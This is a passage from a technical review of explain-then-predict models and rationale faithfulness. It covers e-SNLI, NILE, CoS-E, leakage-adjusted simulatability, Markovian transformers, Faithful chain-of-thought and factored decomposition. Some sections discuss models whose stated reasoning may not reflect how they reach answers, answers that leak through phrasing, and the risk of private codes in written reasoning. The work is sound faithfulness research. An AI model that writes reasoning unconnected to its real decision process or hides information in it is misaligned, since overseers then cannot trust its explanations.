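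A rough calculation suggests that the content of the explanations may matter little. Suppose the explainer in effect picks a label as accurately as the ordinary classifier, 84.01% of the time, and writes an explanation in that label's usual wording. If the predictor recovers the intended label 96.83% of the time, both steps succeed in 0.8401 × 0.9683 = 81.3% of cases. Both fail in another 0.5%, and with three labels, about half of those cases land on the correct label by luck. The total is 81.6%, close to the measured accuracies of 81.59% and 81.71%. A two-point loss is therefore what one would expect if the explanation conveyed only a label. The match doesn't prove that the explainer works this way, since one that reasoned its way to equally accurate explanations could score the same.

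There is some evidence on the other side. A network that saw only the second sentence of each pair labelled 66 of the first 100 test pairs correctly but wrote correct explanations for fewer than 7 of them. Shortcuts in the data that are good enough for labels are therefore little help in writing a correct explanation, so an explainer that does write one has probably learned something about the pair, although the predictor can still choose the right label from an incorrect explanation.

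Some explanations don't determine the label unless their wording gives it away. "A woman is a person" explains both why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park" and why it contradicts "There is no person in the park". A predictor given only the explanation has to guess between entailment and contradiction. Better wording would remove the ambiguity here, but only by stating the relation between the sentences, which amounts to stating the label.

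Explanations from the same model can also conflict with each other. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020) describes a method that searches for inputs on which a model contradicts its own earlier explanation, for example by generating one explanation that an image contains a dog and another that it doesn't. A leading model trained on e-SNLI produced a significant number of these contradictions, which means that either the explanations don't describe how the model reaches its labels or that process is flawed.

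### One explanation for each label

Kumar and Talukdar (2020), in *NILE*, argue that an explainer trained to justify the correct label must first work out that label, so its explanation is a justification after the fact. They instead generate an explanation for each of the three labels, using three copies of GPT-2, a pretrained text generator, each fine-tuned on the human explanations for one label. For the guitar pair, the three copies would produce something like the three sentences above. A RoBERTa predictor then chooses among them. Because all three kinds of phrasing are always present, the phrasing can't reveal which label is correct.

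In the strictest version, the predictor receives only the explanations. It can score each one separately, roughly by whether it sounds true, or read all three together. In another version, the predictor also receives the original pair. Kumar and Talukdar compared these with a RoBERTa classifier that reads only the pair, and with a single-explanation model like that of Camburu and colleagues, rebuilt from GPT-2 and RoBERTa. The models were trained on SNLI. The MNLI column shows how they did on that more varied dataset without further training.

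| What the predictor receives | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| The pair only | 91.49 | 79.29 |
| One explanation | 86.22 | 56.11 |
| Three explanations, scored separately | 84.13 | 54.95 |
| Three explanations, read together | 88.11 | 61.33 |
| The pair and three explanations | 90.91 | 72.94 |

Pretraining made the explanations much better. On the first 100 SNLI test pairs, judges accepted about 92% of the single-explanation model's explanations where the label was right, compared with 64% for the best recurrent model in 2018, though the judges and grading scale differed. Yet the accuracy gap between the full-text model and the explain-then-predict model widened from 2.3 to 5.3 points, because the full-text model gained more from pretraining. The gap narrows to 3.4 points when the model writes three explanations and predicts from them together.

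Part of that improvement may come from the predictor reconstructing the sentence pair. Three explanations mention more of the original sentences than one does, so a predictor that reads all three can partly work out what the sentences were and classify them itself. A user who sees only the winning explanation doesn't see everything the predictor used, so the guarantee holds only if the model displays all three.

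Accuracy falls much more on MNLI, where the predictors that receive only explanations lose 18 to 24 points. The explainers write worse explanations for unfamiliar sentences, and these predictors have no other input. When the predictor also receives the sentence pair, the loss is 6 points.

If the predictor sees the pair, giveaway wording becomes a problem again in a subtler form. The predictor receives the guitar pair with one explanation at a time and scores how well they fit. It can recognise "Just because … doesn't mean …" as the wording of a neutral explanation, judge from the pair alone whether the label is neutral, and give a high score if it is, without using the explanation's content.

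Kumar and Talukdar tested for this by replacing each explanation with a random one of the same kind from another pair. Accuracy on validation data for a version without any safeguard fell only from about 91.6% to between 88.1% and 89.6%. They then added training examples in which the predictor had to score the pair's own explanation above borrowed ones of the same kind. With random explanations, accuracy now fell to 35.3% or 31.6%, about the level of guessing, while accuracy with the proper explanations dropped by less than half a point.

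This shows that the retrained predictor responds to the content of explanations. But the test closely matches the extra training, and a borrowed explanation usually mentions different people and objects, so the predictor could reject it as off topic without distinguishing true on-topic explanations from false ones. Kumar and Talukdar acknowledge that other shortcuts may remain, and they see the ability to test for them as the main advantage of their design.

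### Explanations that raised accuracy

In 2019, explanations had appeared to improve accuracy. In *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) collected CoS-E, the human explanations for commonsense questions that include the hamburger example. They fine-tuned GPT, the predecessor of GPT-2, to write an explanation from a question and its answer choices. A BERT predictor then scored each choice separately, given the question and the generated explanation. The table gives accuracy on the 950 development questions, each with three choices.

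| What the predictor receives, besides the choices | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Question | 63.8 |
| Question and generated explanation | 72.6 |
| Question and human explanation | 89.8 |
| Human explanation only | 84.5 |
| Only the words people highlighted in the question | 53.0 |

The generated explanations raised accuracy by 8.8 points. This is consistent with the argument that a perfect reader can't gain from a rationale, because BERT is not a perfect reader. GPT had learned different things in pretraining, and its explanations gave BERT some of that knowledge. BERT also still had the question, so the result shows that explanations can be useful extra input, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy a predictor loses when it has to rely on them.

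Generated explanations didn't reliably help even as extra input. CommonsenseQA, the question set behind CoS-E, soon had a harder five-choice version, v1.11, on which BERT scored 56.7% alone and 55.7% with generated explanations. In some of the errors, the explanation contained the correct answer but BERT still chose another. For a question about the main purpose of a bath, the explanation was "to clean yourself", but BERT didn't pick "cleanness".

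The predictor relied on the explanations. When Rajani and colleagues rewrote 50 of them by hand to be misleading, accuracy fell from 60% to 30%, below the 50% that a model without explanations scored.

The human explanations have the same problem as those in e-SNLI, in a cruder form. The annotators knew the correct answer, and 58% of their explanations contain it, so a predictor can do well by finding which choice the explanation mentions. Explanations that shared no word with any answer choice raised accuracy only to 67.6%, but these were just 23% of the explanations, so the small gain is weak evidence of how much a typical explanation of this kind would help.

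Given only the human explanation and the answer choices, crowd workers picked the annotator's answer 52% of the time, compared with 84.5% for BERT. BERT had trained on thousands of explanations and may have learned patterns in the annotators' wording that people don't notice. The workers may also have been careless, since people should be able to find an answer that the explanation states outright.

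### Joint models and their freedom to ignore the explanation

Wiegreffe and colleagues built both designs from the same pretrained language model, T5, and compared them. Their pipeline is an explain-then-predict model made of two separately trained copies of T5. Their joint model is a single T5 that writes the label, then the word "explanation", then the explanation. The table gives accuracy in percent. CoS-E v1.0 has three answer choices per question and v1.11 has five.

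| Dataset | Label only | Joint model | Cost | Pipeline | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 90.95 | 90.81 | 0.1 | 89.11 | 1.8 |
| CoS-E v1.0 | 69.16 | 64.84 | 4.3 | 53.47 | 15.7 |
| CoS-E v1.11 | 61.75 | 55.61 | 6.1 | 45.45 | 16.3 |

The pipeline does worse than the joint model despite having twice as many parameters. The joint model keeps most of its accuracy because it produces the label from the full input before writing the explanation. It is trained both to produce the correct label and to imitate the human explanation, but the training objective doesn't require the two to be related, so a large network can learn them as separate skills. The joint model still loses 4 to 6 points on CoS-E, probably because learning to write explanations from a few thousand examples interferes with learning to answer.

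Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore tested whether the label and explanation are at least connected inside the joint model. In one test, they added random noise to the vectors of the input words. On the hamburger question, the model kept the answer "have fun" and a sensible explanation up to a noise variance of 15. At 20, the answer changed and the explanation became "a hamburger is a hamburger". Across the CoS-E v1.0 questions, labels and explanations also broke down at about the same level of noise. In the other test, they removed input words and retrained the model. Removing the words that mattered most for the label made the explanations worse than removing random words did, and removing the words that mattered most for the explanation likewise reduced label accuracy.

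They describe these as necessary conditions for a faithful explanation, and the tests are fairly easy to pass. One network produces both the label and the explanation from the same internal representation of the input, so noise that garbles this representation damages both, even if the explanation has no bearing on the label. The same words may also matter to both because they are the important words in the question. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) still describes it as a general open problem that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without matching the model's decision process.

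### Measuring what an explanation adds

One way to judge an explanation is by whether it helps an observer predict the model's output, a property called simulatability. But an explanation that only states the answer, such as "The answer is have fun", lets the observer predict the output perfectly without explaining anything. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proposes a score that corrects for this. The observer is another T5 that tries to predict the model's output from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. An explanation leaks if the observer can predict the output from it alone.

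The score starts from the observer's gain, which is its accuracy with both the input and the explanation minus its accuracy with the input alone. This gain is calculated separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, and the final score is the plain average of the two:

LAS = ½ (gain on leaking explanations + gain on non-leaking explanations).

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak the output. Given only the input, the observer is right on 70 of these 80 and on 12 of the other 20. Given the explanation too, it is right on all 80 and on 11 of the 20. Its accuracy rises by 12.5 points in the first group and falls by 5 in the second, so the LAS, which averages the two changes, is 3.75 points. Without the correction, the gain would be 9 points, all of it from the explanations that leak.

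By this definition, about 97% of the human explanations in e-SNLI leak and about 85% of those in CoS-E. Predictors that read only the human explanations have similar accuracies, 96.83% and 84.84%, because accuracy and leakage measure almost the same thing here. An explain-then-predict model can't work without leakage, since its predictor has to get the label from the explanation. Hase and colleagues don't consider leakage a fault in itself. A complete argument for an answer also leaks the answer, and their score can't distinguish such an argument from giveaway phrasing.

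They compared human explanations with those of four kinds of T5 model. Two of the models write an explanation first and then give it to a predictor with the input, as Rajani and colleagues did. One writes a single explanation, and the other writes one for each possible answer, as in NILE. The other two are joint models that learn to answer and explain in one network, and differ in whether the explanation can depend on the chosen answer.

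| Source of explanations | Observer accuracy, SNLI | LAS, SNLI | Observer accuracy, CoS-E | LAS, CoS-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.36 | 4.31 | 90.11 | 14.73 |
| One explanation, then predict | 93.87 | 0.55 | 82.21 | 3.76 |
| One explanation per answer, then predict | 99.84 | 6.74 | 88.53 | 10.32 |
| Joint, explanation independent of answer | 93.72 | −15.83 | 81.05 | −7.07 |
| Joint, explanation depends on answer | 99.97 | 4.34 | 92.31 | −1.31 |

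The last row shows why the correction matters. On CoS-E, the observer predicted this model's answers more accurately than those of any other source, but the LAS is slightly negative because the explanations mostly repeated the answer. Writing one explanation per answer came closest to the human scores.

The SNLI scores are uncertain. When nearly all explanations leak, the few that don't still count for half of the score, and the 95% confidence intervals for the two highest SNLI scores extend more than 4 points either way. The observer, a T5 model, is also only a stand-in for a person. When three of the researchers took its place for 600 examples, their judgements of which explanations leak agreed fairly well with T5's (a rank correlation of 0.53), but their judgements of how much an explanation helped agreed less well (0.29). They found that 87 of the 214 explanations T5 had classed as non-leaking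 gave the answer away.

Crowd workers also rated the explanations from 1 to 5. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation leaked the answer, and LAS was barely related to the ratings. Judging an explain-then-predict model by how convincing people find its explanations would therefore tend to reward explanations that leak the answer.

Hase and colleagues report that none of their four models was significantly less accurate than T5 without explanations. The largest drops were 0.47 points on SNLI and 2.10 on CoS-E, and they take this as evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. But in all four designs the network that chooses the answer also reads the full input, so there was little reason to expect a loss. The explanations did not raise accuracy either, although GPT's explanations had done so for BERT in 2019. T5 is a stronger model than BERT and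 may already have learned the information those explanations added.

### Where the accuracy goes

The T5 results give a rough estimate of how much of the loss in a strict explain-then-predict model comes from the explainer and how much from the predictor. The calculation that matched the 2018 model on e-SNLI also works for the T5 pipeline. The label-only T5 is right 90.95% of the time, and the predictor is right on 97.67% of human explanations, which together give 88.9%, close to the measured 89.11%. So on e-SNLI the explainer seems to lose almost no accuracy, and the 1.8-point loss is about what one would expect from the few explanations whose label is unclear.

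On CoS-E v1.0 the same calculation gives 61.0%, but the pipeline scored only 53.47%. The 7.5-point gap suggests errors in the generated explanations. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that the explainer did better if it chose an answer first. The same predictor scored 62.00% with the joint model's explanations, close to the calculated figure. The pipeline's explainer trains only on human explanations, not on the correct answers, so it has to learn indirectly which answer to support. Choosing the answer first recovers more than half of the 15.7-point loss, but the predictor then merely reads off an answer chosen before the explanation was written.

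Some of the remaining loss comes from information that explanations leave out. Adding the question back raised the predictor's accuracy by 5.6 points on v1.0 and by 12.2 points on v1.11, from 68.63% to 80.84%. The v1.11 explanations are also poorer. Hase and colleagues note that about a fifth of them come from a small set of duplicates unrelated to the question. Asking annotators for self-contained explanations, as Camburu and colleagues did, can reduce this loss, but Wiegreffe and colleagues consider such explanations an unnatural way to solve the task.

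The number of human explanations probably matters too. The e-SNLI explainer was trained on about 549,000 pairs with three labels, while the CoS-E v1.0 explainer had only 7,610 questions with 6,387 different answer options, so answers rarely repeated. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that this is why the pipeline does so much better on e-SNLI. But the two tasks also differ in how much outside knowledge they require, and none of these studies trained an explain-then-predict model on different amounts of explanation data for one task. It is therefore unknown how much of the 16-point loss on CoS-E would disappear with more explanations.

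## Large language models restricted to a quoted or written rationale

Camburu and colleagues trained their explainer on hundreds of thousands of human explanations, but a large language model can write out its reasoning with a few examples in its prompt, or none. This reasoning, called a chain of thought, often makes the answer that follows more accurate. Whether it counts as a rationale in the strict sense depends on what the model can still read when it answers.

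### What the answering step can read

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) uses the example question of whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. A model might write that The Shins formed in 1996 and Paramore in 2004, and then answer "yes". In ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, the question stays in the input, so the model can use the two dates or ignore them and answer directly from the question.

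The answer is guaranteed to be faithful to the reasoning only if a program removes the question and passes the reasoning alone to the answering step. If the reasoning contains only two dates, they don't show whether the question asked about "before" or "after", so the reasoning must also repeat the question or state the answer.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested how much a model's answer depends on its chain of thought when it can still see the question. They inserted a mistake into one step, let the model continue from there, and asked for the answer again. The answer changed only 9.6% of the time. The model may have corrected the mistake in some of the unchanged cases, but the low figure suggests that it often didn't need its written reasoning.

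In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked a judge model to predict another model's answer to a question about a passage. The judge's accuracy rose by 18 to 24 points when it read that model's chain of thought for an earlier question about the same passage, and by 3 to 4 points when it read an explanation written after the earlier answer. One model's reasoning also helped the judge predict other models' answers, so much of the gain came from information about the passage. The models could read the passage throughout, so the experiment doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by predicting from a rationale alone.

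### Sentences quoted from death reports

*Evidence-Anchored Overdose Death Prediction from Death Investigation Reports*, a recent paper, measures how much accuracy a model loses when it must predict from quoted rationales. When someone dies unexpectedly, an investigator describes the scene in a report, which is available long before toxicology results. The task is to predict from this report whether the death was an overdose.

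Experts listed 18 kinds of evidence, such as a history of opioid use or a cut straw at the scene. The selector, a small pretrained transformer called Clinical ModernBERT, decides which kinds of evidence each sentence supports. The rationale contains every sentence that supports at least one kind, with no length limit. Nobody had labelled the sentences by hand, so the selector was trained on the majority vote of three larger language models. This resembles the distillation into small selectors described earlier, except that the teachers label kinds of evidence instead of predicting the outcome.

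As in FRESH, a separate classifier then trains on the selected sentences and gives the selector no feedback. The selector also never trains on the overdose label. The table gives macro F1 on 927 test reports, of which 598 describe overdoses.

| Classifier | Whole report | Selected sentences only | Cost in points | Report and selected sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | .811 | .778 | 3.3 | .829 |
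| Qwen3-8B | .766 | .765 | 0.1 | .831 |
| DeepSeek | .82 | .77 | 5 | .83 |
| Clinical ModernBERT | .78 | .71 | 7 | .81 |

The study concludes that the selected sentences alone are not sufficient. This fits three of the classifiers, but Qwen3's loss was negligible. However, Qwen3 also had a weak baseline, and its score rose by 6.5 points when it received the selected sentences alongside the report. The sentences came from the report, so they added no information, but they directed the classifier to what the experts considered important. With the sentences alone, Qwen3 scored 6.6 points lower and Llama 5.1 points lower than with both the sentences and the report.

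Llama loses 1.8 points on the 545 reports for which experts had recorded the kinds of evidence, and 5.5 points on the other 382. Overdoses make up 82% of the first group and 39% of the second, so the classifier's task differs between them.

The study's figures for each kind of evidence measure how well the selector finds the right sentences, not how accurately the classifier predicts overdoses. Experts corrected some of the selections, and the researchers compared the selector's F1 with and without these corrections. The table shows ten of the 18 kinds of evidence and the number of annotated test reports in which experts recorded each.

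| Evidence | Reports | F1 without feedback | F1 with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other paraphernalia at the scene | 205 | .480 | .656 |
| History of cocaine use | 173 | .869 | .867 |
| History of opioid use | 164 | .707 | .782 |
| Powder or residue at the scene | 133 | .754 | .807 |
| Injection equipment at the scene | 53 | .818 | .787 |
| History of benzodiazepine use | 25 | .263 | .519 |
| History of methamphetamine or other stimulant use | 14 | .303 | .622 |
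| Misuse of other prescription drugs | 10 | 0 | .324 |
| History of PCP use | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| History of ketamine use | 2 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Average of all 18 | | .602 | .684 |

The selector does well on common, concrete evidence and badly on most of the rare kinds, where two or three reports can decide the score. It can miss one kind of evidence in a sentence and still include that sentence in the rationale. For example, a sentence that lists cocaine and benzodiazepines stays in if the selector recognises only the cocaine.

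Two of the study's examples show different causes of lost accuracy. In one overdose case, the selector kept only two sentences, one reporting that no illicit drugs were found and one reporting that the family denied drug use. The classifier therefore had no evidence of an overdose and got the label wrong. In another, the selector kept mentions of a cut straw, a loose pill and what looked like crushed pills, but the classifier still gave more weight to the family's denial. A better selector could fix the first error but not the second. An expert who reads the quoted sentences before the classifier runs could also catch the first.

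### Selecting passages before writing

The same approach can produce whole texts instead of labels. *Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) splits the writing of a summary or long answer into three steps. A model copies relevant passages from the source documents, groups them into a plan with one group per sentence, and then writes each sentence from its group. The passages also serve as citations, so a reader can check each sentence against a few dozen words instead of a whole document.

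They compared this method with models that write the text in one go, prompting Gemini in one set of experiments and fine-tuning PRIMERA, a smaller model designed for summaries, in the other. They scored the outputs with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that an output shares, in order, with a reference text.

| Model | Summaries | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, in one go | 19.0 | 33.1 |
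| Gemini, passages first, three steps | 16.7 | 35.8 |
| Gemini, passages first, planning and writing together | 19.5 | 38.6 |
| PRIMERA, in one go | 19.9 | 32.2 |
| PRIMERA, passages first, three steps | 16.5 | 24.7 |
| PRIMERA, passages first, selection and planning together | 18.0 | 27.0 |

Gemini's better variant loses nothing overall and gains 5.5 points on long answers. But its writing step isn't restricted to the chosen passages, because it still receives the source text with those passages highlighted. Slobodkin and colleagues examined 109 sentences that annotators had judged unsupported by their citations, and found that the details missing from the citations often came from text next to the highlights. PRIMERA's writing step is more restricted, receiving only the selected passages, the sentences written so far and, for long answers, the question. PRIMERA loses 1.9 to 3.4 points on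 summaries and 5.2 to 7.5 on answers, though some of that loss may come from errors that build up over the separate steps.

The gain on long answers is also uncertain. The test had only 45 questions. Language models wrote the reference answers, and annotators had found these models' statements well supported by quoted excerpts, so the references probably favour a method that stays close to quotations.

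Human raters compared Gemini's better variant with a Gemini baseline that cites whole documents. They rated the variant's summaries slightly more fluent (4.9 against 4.7 out of 5) and its answers slightly less helpful (4.5 against 4.7). They took 22 seconds to check its summaries against the citations, compared with 47 for the baseline's, and 35 seconds to check its answers, compared with 59. Its citations fully supported 94.4% of the sentences in the answers, up from 87.6% for the baseline, but only 79.9% of those in the summaries, down from 89.3%.

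### Answering from the reasoning alone

*Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) applies the strict restriction to written reasoning. A language model reads the question and writes its reasoning, up to a maximum length. The same model must then produce the answer from the reasoning alone, without the question. Like the T5 pipelines, it is an explain-then-predict model, but it learns from correct answers and needs no human explanations.

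The model learns by trial and error. It writes several versions of the reasoning for a question, and each version earns the reward

ln p(answer | reasoning) − ln p₀(answer | reasoning₀),

where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, and p₀ and reasoning₀ come from a frozen copy of the original model. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6 and the frozen copy gives it 0.15, the reward is ln 4, or about 1.39. Training makes the better versions more likely with the same score-function gradient that Lei and colleagues used for masks. It also adjusts the model directly to predict the answer better from a given piece of reasoning. A KL penalty keeps the writing close to the frozen copy's, which discourages private codes.

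For comparison, Viteri and colleagues trained a second model with the same settings and length limits, but left the question visible while it answered. Both models started from Llama 3.1 8B. GSM8K and SVAMP contain math word problems, ARC-Challenge contains school science questions, and MMLU contains multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. The arithmetic task is to add fifteen numbers between 1 and 99. The table gives accuracy in percent.

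| Task | Reasoning limit in tokens | Before training | Question visible | Reasoning only | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 100 | 19.6 | 63.3 | 57.1 | 6.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 50 | 36.1 | 78.6 | 79.9 | −1.3 |
| MMLU | 150 | 21.4 | 68.7 | 55.5 | 13.2 |
| SVAMP | 50 | 18.0 | 43.3 | 42.3 | 1.0 |
| Arithmetic | 150 | 1.0 | 97.0 | 98.0 | −1.0 |
| Average | | 19.2 | 70.2 | 66.6 | 3.6 |

The average loss is only 3 to 4 points, as Viteri and colleagues emphasise, but the loss on MMLU is 13.2 points. Answering an MMLU question requires the wording of four answer choices as well as the question, and 150 tokens of reasoning may not have room for all of it. The loss on GSM8K may come partly from the training method. When Viteri and colleagues trained the restricted model without the direct adjustment, it scored 62.2 on GSM8K, only 1.1 points below the model that could read the question. The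 same change lowered its MMLU score to 46.6, so it isn't a general remedy.

The training changed how the model reasons. On the arithmetic task, the original model listed the numbers and then gave a wrong total, such as 2314, which is more than fifteen numbers below 100 can add up to. The trained model added one number at a time and wrote down each partial sum.

Viteri and colleagues deleted or altered parts of the reasoning to check that the answer depends on it. Averaged over the five tasks, these changes lowered the restricted model's accuracy by 8.9 points more than they lowered the accuracy of the model that also saw the question. This gap follows largely from the design, since the restricted model sees only the reasoning. They also gave Llama's reasoning to other models, including the much older and weaker GPT-2, and found that it became more useful to them as Llama's training progressed.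 GPT-2 is unlikely to decode a sophisticated private code, so this is good evidence against one. It doesn't rule out leakage, because GPT-2 could also benefit from reasoning that simply states the answer.

Viteri and colleagues accept that the model could work out the answer while reading the question and then write reasoning that happens to support it. They claim only that the reasoning is sufficient for the answer.

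### Letting a program compute the answer

A conventional program can replace the neural network in the answering step. In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu et al., 2023), a language model translates the question into code or another formal language, and a program then runs the translation to get the answer.

Suppose the question is how many pencils Mia has left if she buys three packs of twelve and gives away seven. The model might write

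packs = 3; per_pack = 12; given = 7; answer = packs × per_pack − given,

and the computer returns 29. The code is the rationale and the computer is the predictor. This is a stronger guarantee than a trained predictor can offer, because the computer applies fixed rules and can't learn a code from the translator. A reader can also check every step.

The translator can still leak the answer by doing the arithmetic itself and writing "answer = 29". The computer then prints 29, but the rationale doesn't explain the answer. The guarantee also doesn't cover whether the translation matches the question. If the translator wrote a plus sign instead of the minus, the computer would correctly solve the wrong problem and return 43. *Logic-LM* (2023), which uses the same approach for logic puzzles, therefore limits its claim of faithful reasoning to problems that the language model has formulated correctly.

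In 2023, Lyu and colleagues reported that the method beat ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, with a 21.4% relative gain in accuracy on questions about how people in a story are related. With GPT-4 and Codex, a model for writing code, it set the best few-shot results at the time on seven datasets and was at least 95% accurate on six of them. The questions in these datasets have a clear formal structure, so they suit translation into code.

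Later comparisons on harder logic problems are less favourable. In *A Comparative Study of Neurosymbolic AI Approaches to Interpretable Logical Reasoning* (2025), Llama2-7B was 60.6% accurate with ordinary chain of thought and 48.5% accurate when it translated the problems into code for Clingo, a logic solver. The code failed to run 17.8% of the time. If every failed program counted as a wrong answer, the programs that ran were right about 59% of the time, close to the score for chain of thought. Forcing the model to write only valid Clingo code raised its accuracy above the 54.0% reported for Lyu and colleagues' method with GPT-4, but not to 60.6%. The remaining errors included valid code that misrepresented the problem, for example by using words that were not in it.

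*Intermediate Languages Matter* (2025) reports that the choice of formal language also affects accuracy, so part of the measured loss is specific to the language a designer picks. *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) relaxes the strict logic when the translation contains errors or the problem has no unique answer. This may recover some accuracy, but the answer then no longer follows strictly from the translated problem.

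### Answering subquestions separately

Radhakrishnan and colleagues use a method called factored decomposition. The model breaks a question into simpler ones and answers each in a fresh context that doesn't include the original question. It then uses the collected answers to answer the original question.

Factored decomposition keeps irrelevant parts of the question from influencing the intermediate answers. Adding a user remark that suggested a wrong answer lowered accuracy by 21.3 points with chain of thought but by 9.2 points with factored decomposition. Inserting mistakes into the reasoning changed the final answer 9.6% of the time with chain of thought and 33.6% of the time with factored decomposition. Both results suggest that the answer depends more on the written steps with this method. But the model sees the original question along with the collected answers in the final step, so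 it could still ignore those answers, and the method doesn't guarantee faithfulness.

They also tested an intermediate version in which the model writes the same kind of subquestions and answers but does all the work in one context. The model was a fine-tuned version of the one behind Claude 1.3. It answered 300 questions from each of four datasets, so the sampling error on a single score is about 2 points. HotpotQA and StrategyQA need several facts or steps, OpenbookQA covers elementary science, and TruthfulQA tests for common misconceptions. The table gives accuracy in percent.

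| Method | HotpotQA | StrategyQA | OpenbookQA | TruthfulQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer after a few examples | 77.0 | 79.0 | 88.0 | 74.7 | 79.7 |
| Chain of thought | 87.3 | 87.0 | 91.0 | 78.7 | 86.0 |
| Subquestions in one context | 86.7 | 88.0 | 90.3 | 77.3 | 85.6 |
| Subquestions in separate contexts | 83.0 | 83.0 | 85.7 | 75.3 | 81.8 |

### A baseline that also reasons

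Factored decomposition is on average 2.1 points more accurate than answering directly. This difference combines the gain from writing out the steps with the loss from hiding the question. Measuring the loss alone requires a baseline that writes reasoning of the same kind and length with the question visible throughout.

The steps help because a language model does a fixed amount of computation for each word it reads or writes. Viteri and colleagues argue that a hard problem needs more computation than the model can do while reading the question, and that each word it writes adds some. This explains why the untrained model almost never adds fifteen numbers correctly, while both trained models, which write out their partial sums, nearly always do. The improvement is consistent with the inequality in the first section, because the written steps add no information about the answer. They record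 work that the answering step would otherwise have to do.

Using chain of thought as the unrestricted baseline separates these two effects in the results of Radhakrishnan and colleagues. The table gives the differences in points.

| Dataset | Gain from reasoning | Loss from separate contexts | Net change from a direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 10.3 | 4.3 | +6.0 |
| StrategyQA | 8.0 | 4.0 | +4.0 |
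| TruthfulQA | 4.0 | 3.4 | +0.6 |
| OpenbookQA | 3.0 | 5.3 | −2.3 |

Restricting the model to a rationale lowers accuracy by a similar amount on all four datasets, while the gain from reasoning varies from 3 to 10 points. Whether the restricted method beats a direct answer therefore depends almost entirely on how much the task benefits from reasoning. Its advantage is largest on the two datasets whose questions need several steps. On HotpotQA, it improves on direct answers by 6 points, but comparing it only with direct answers would miss a 4-point loss relative to unrestricted reasoning.

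Chain of thought is an imperfect baseline because its reasoning takes a different form. The version with subquestions in one context is a closer match, and compared with it the average loss is 3.8 points instead of 4.2. Neither comparison controls for length, but Viteri and colleagues' does, since both of their models trained with the same length limit. Their restricted model scored 34 points higher on MMLU than the untrained model but 13 points lower than the model that could read the question.

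Methods that use a solver lack a comparison of this kind. Lyu and colleagues' method differs from chain of thought because its answering step can't read the question and because a computer does the calculation. A computer doesn't make arithmetic mistakes, so when the method beats chain of thought, that reliability could be outweighing a real loss from the restriction. The fair baseline would run the same code and then let the language model read the result together with the question. That model could notice the error if the code returned a negative number of pencils.

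Limiting the length of the written reasoning affects accuracy much as limiting the number of highlighted words does. If the limit is longer than the question, the reasoning can repeat the whole question, and the answering step has all the information the unrestricted model has. A small loss of accuracy under a generous limit may therefore mean only that the model copied its input.
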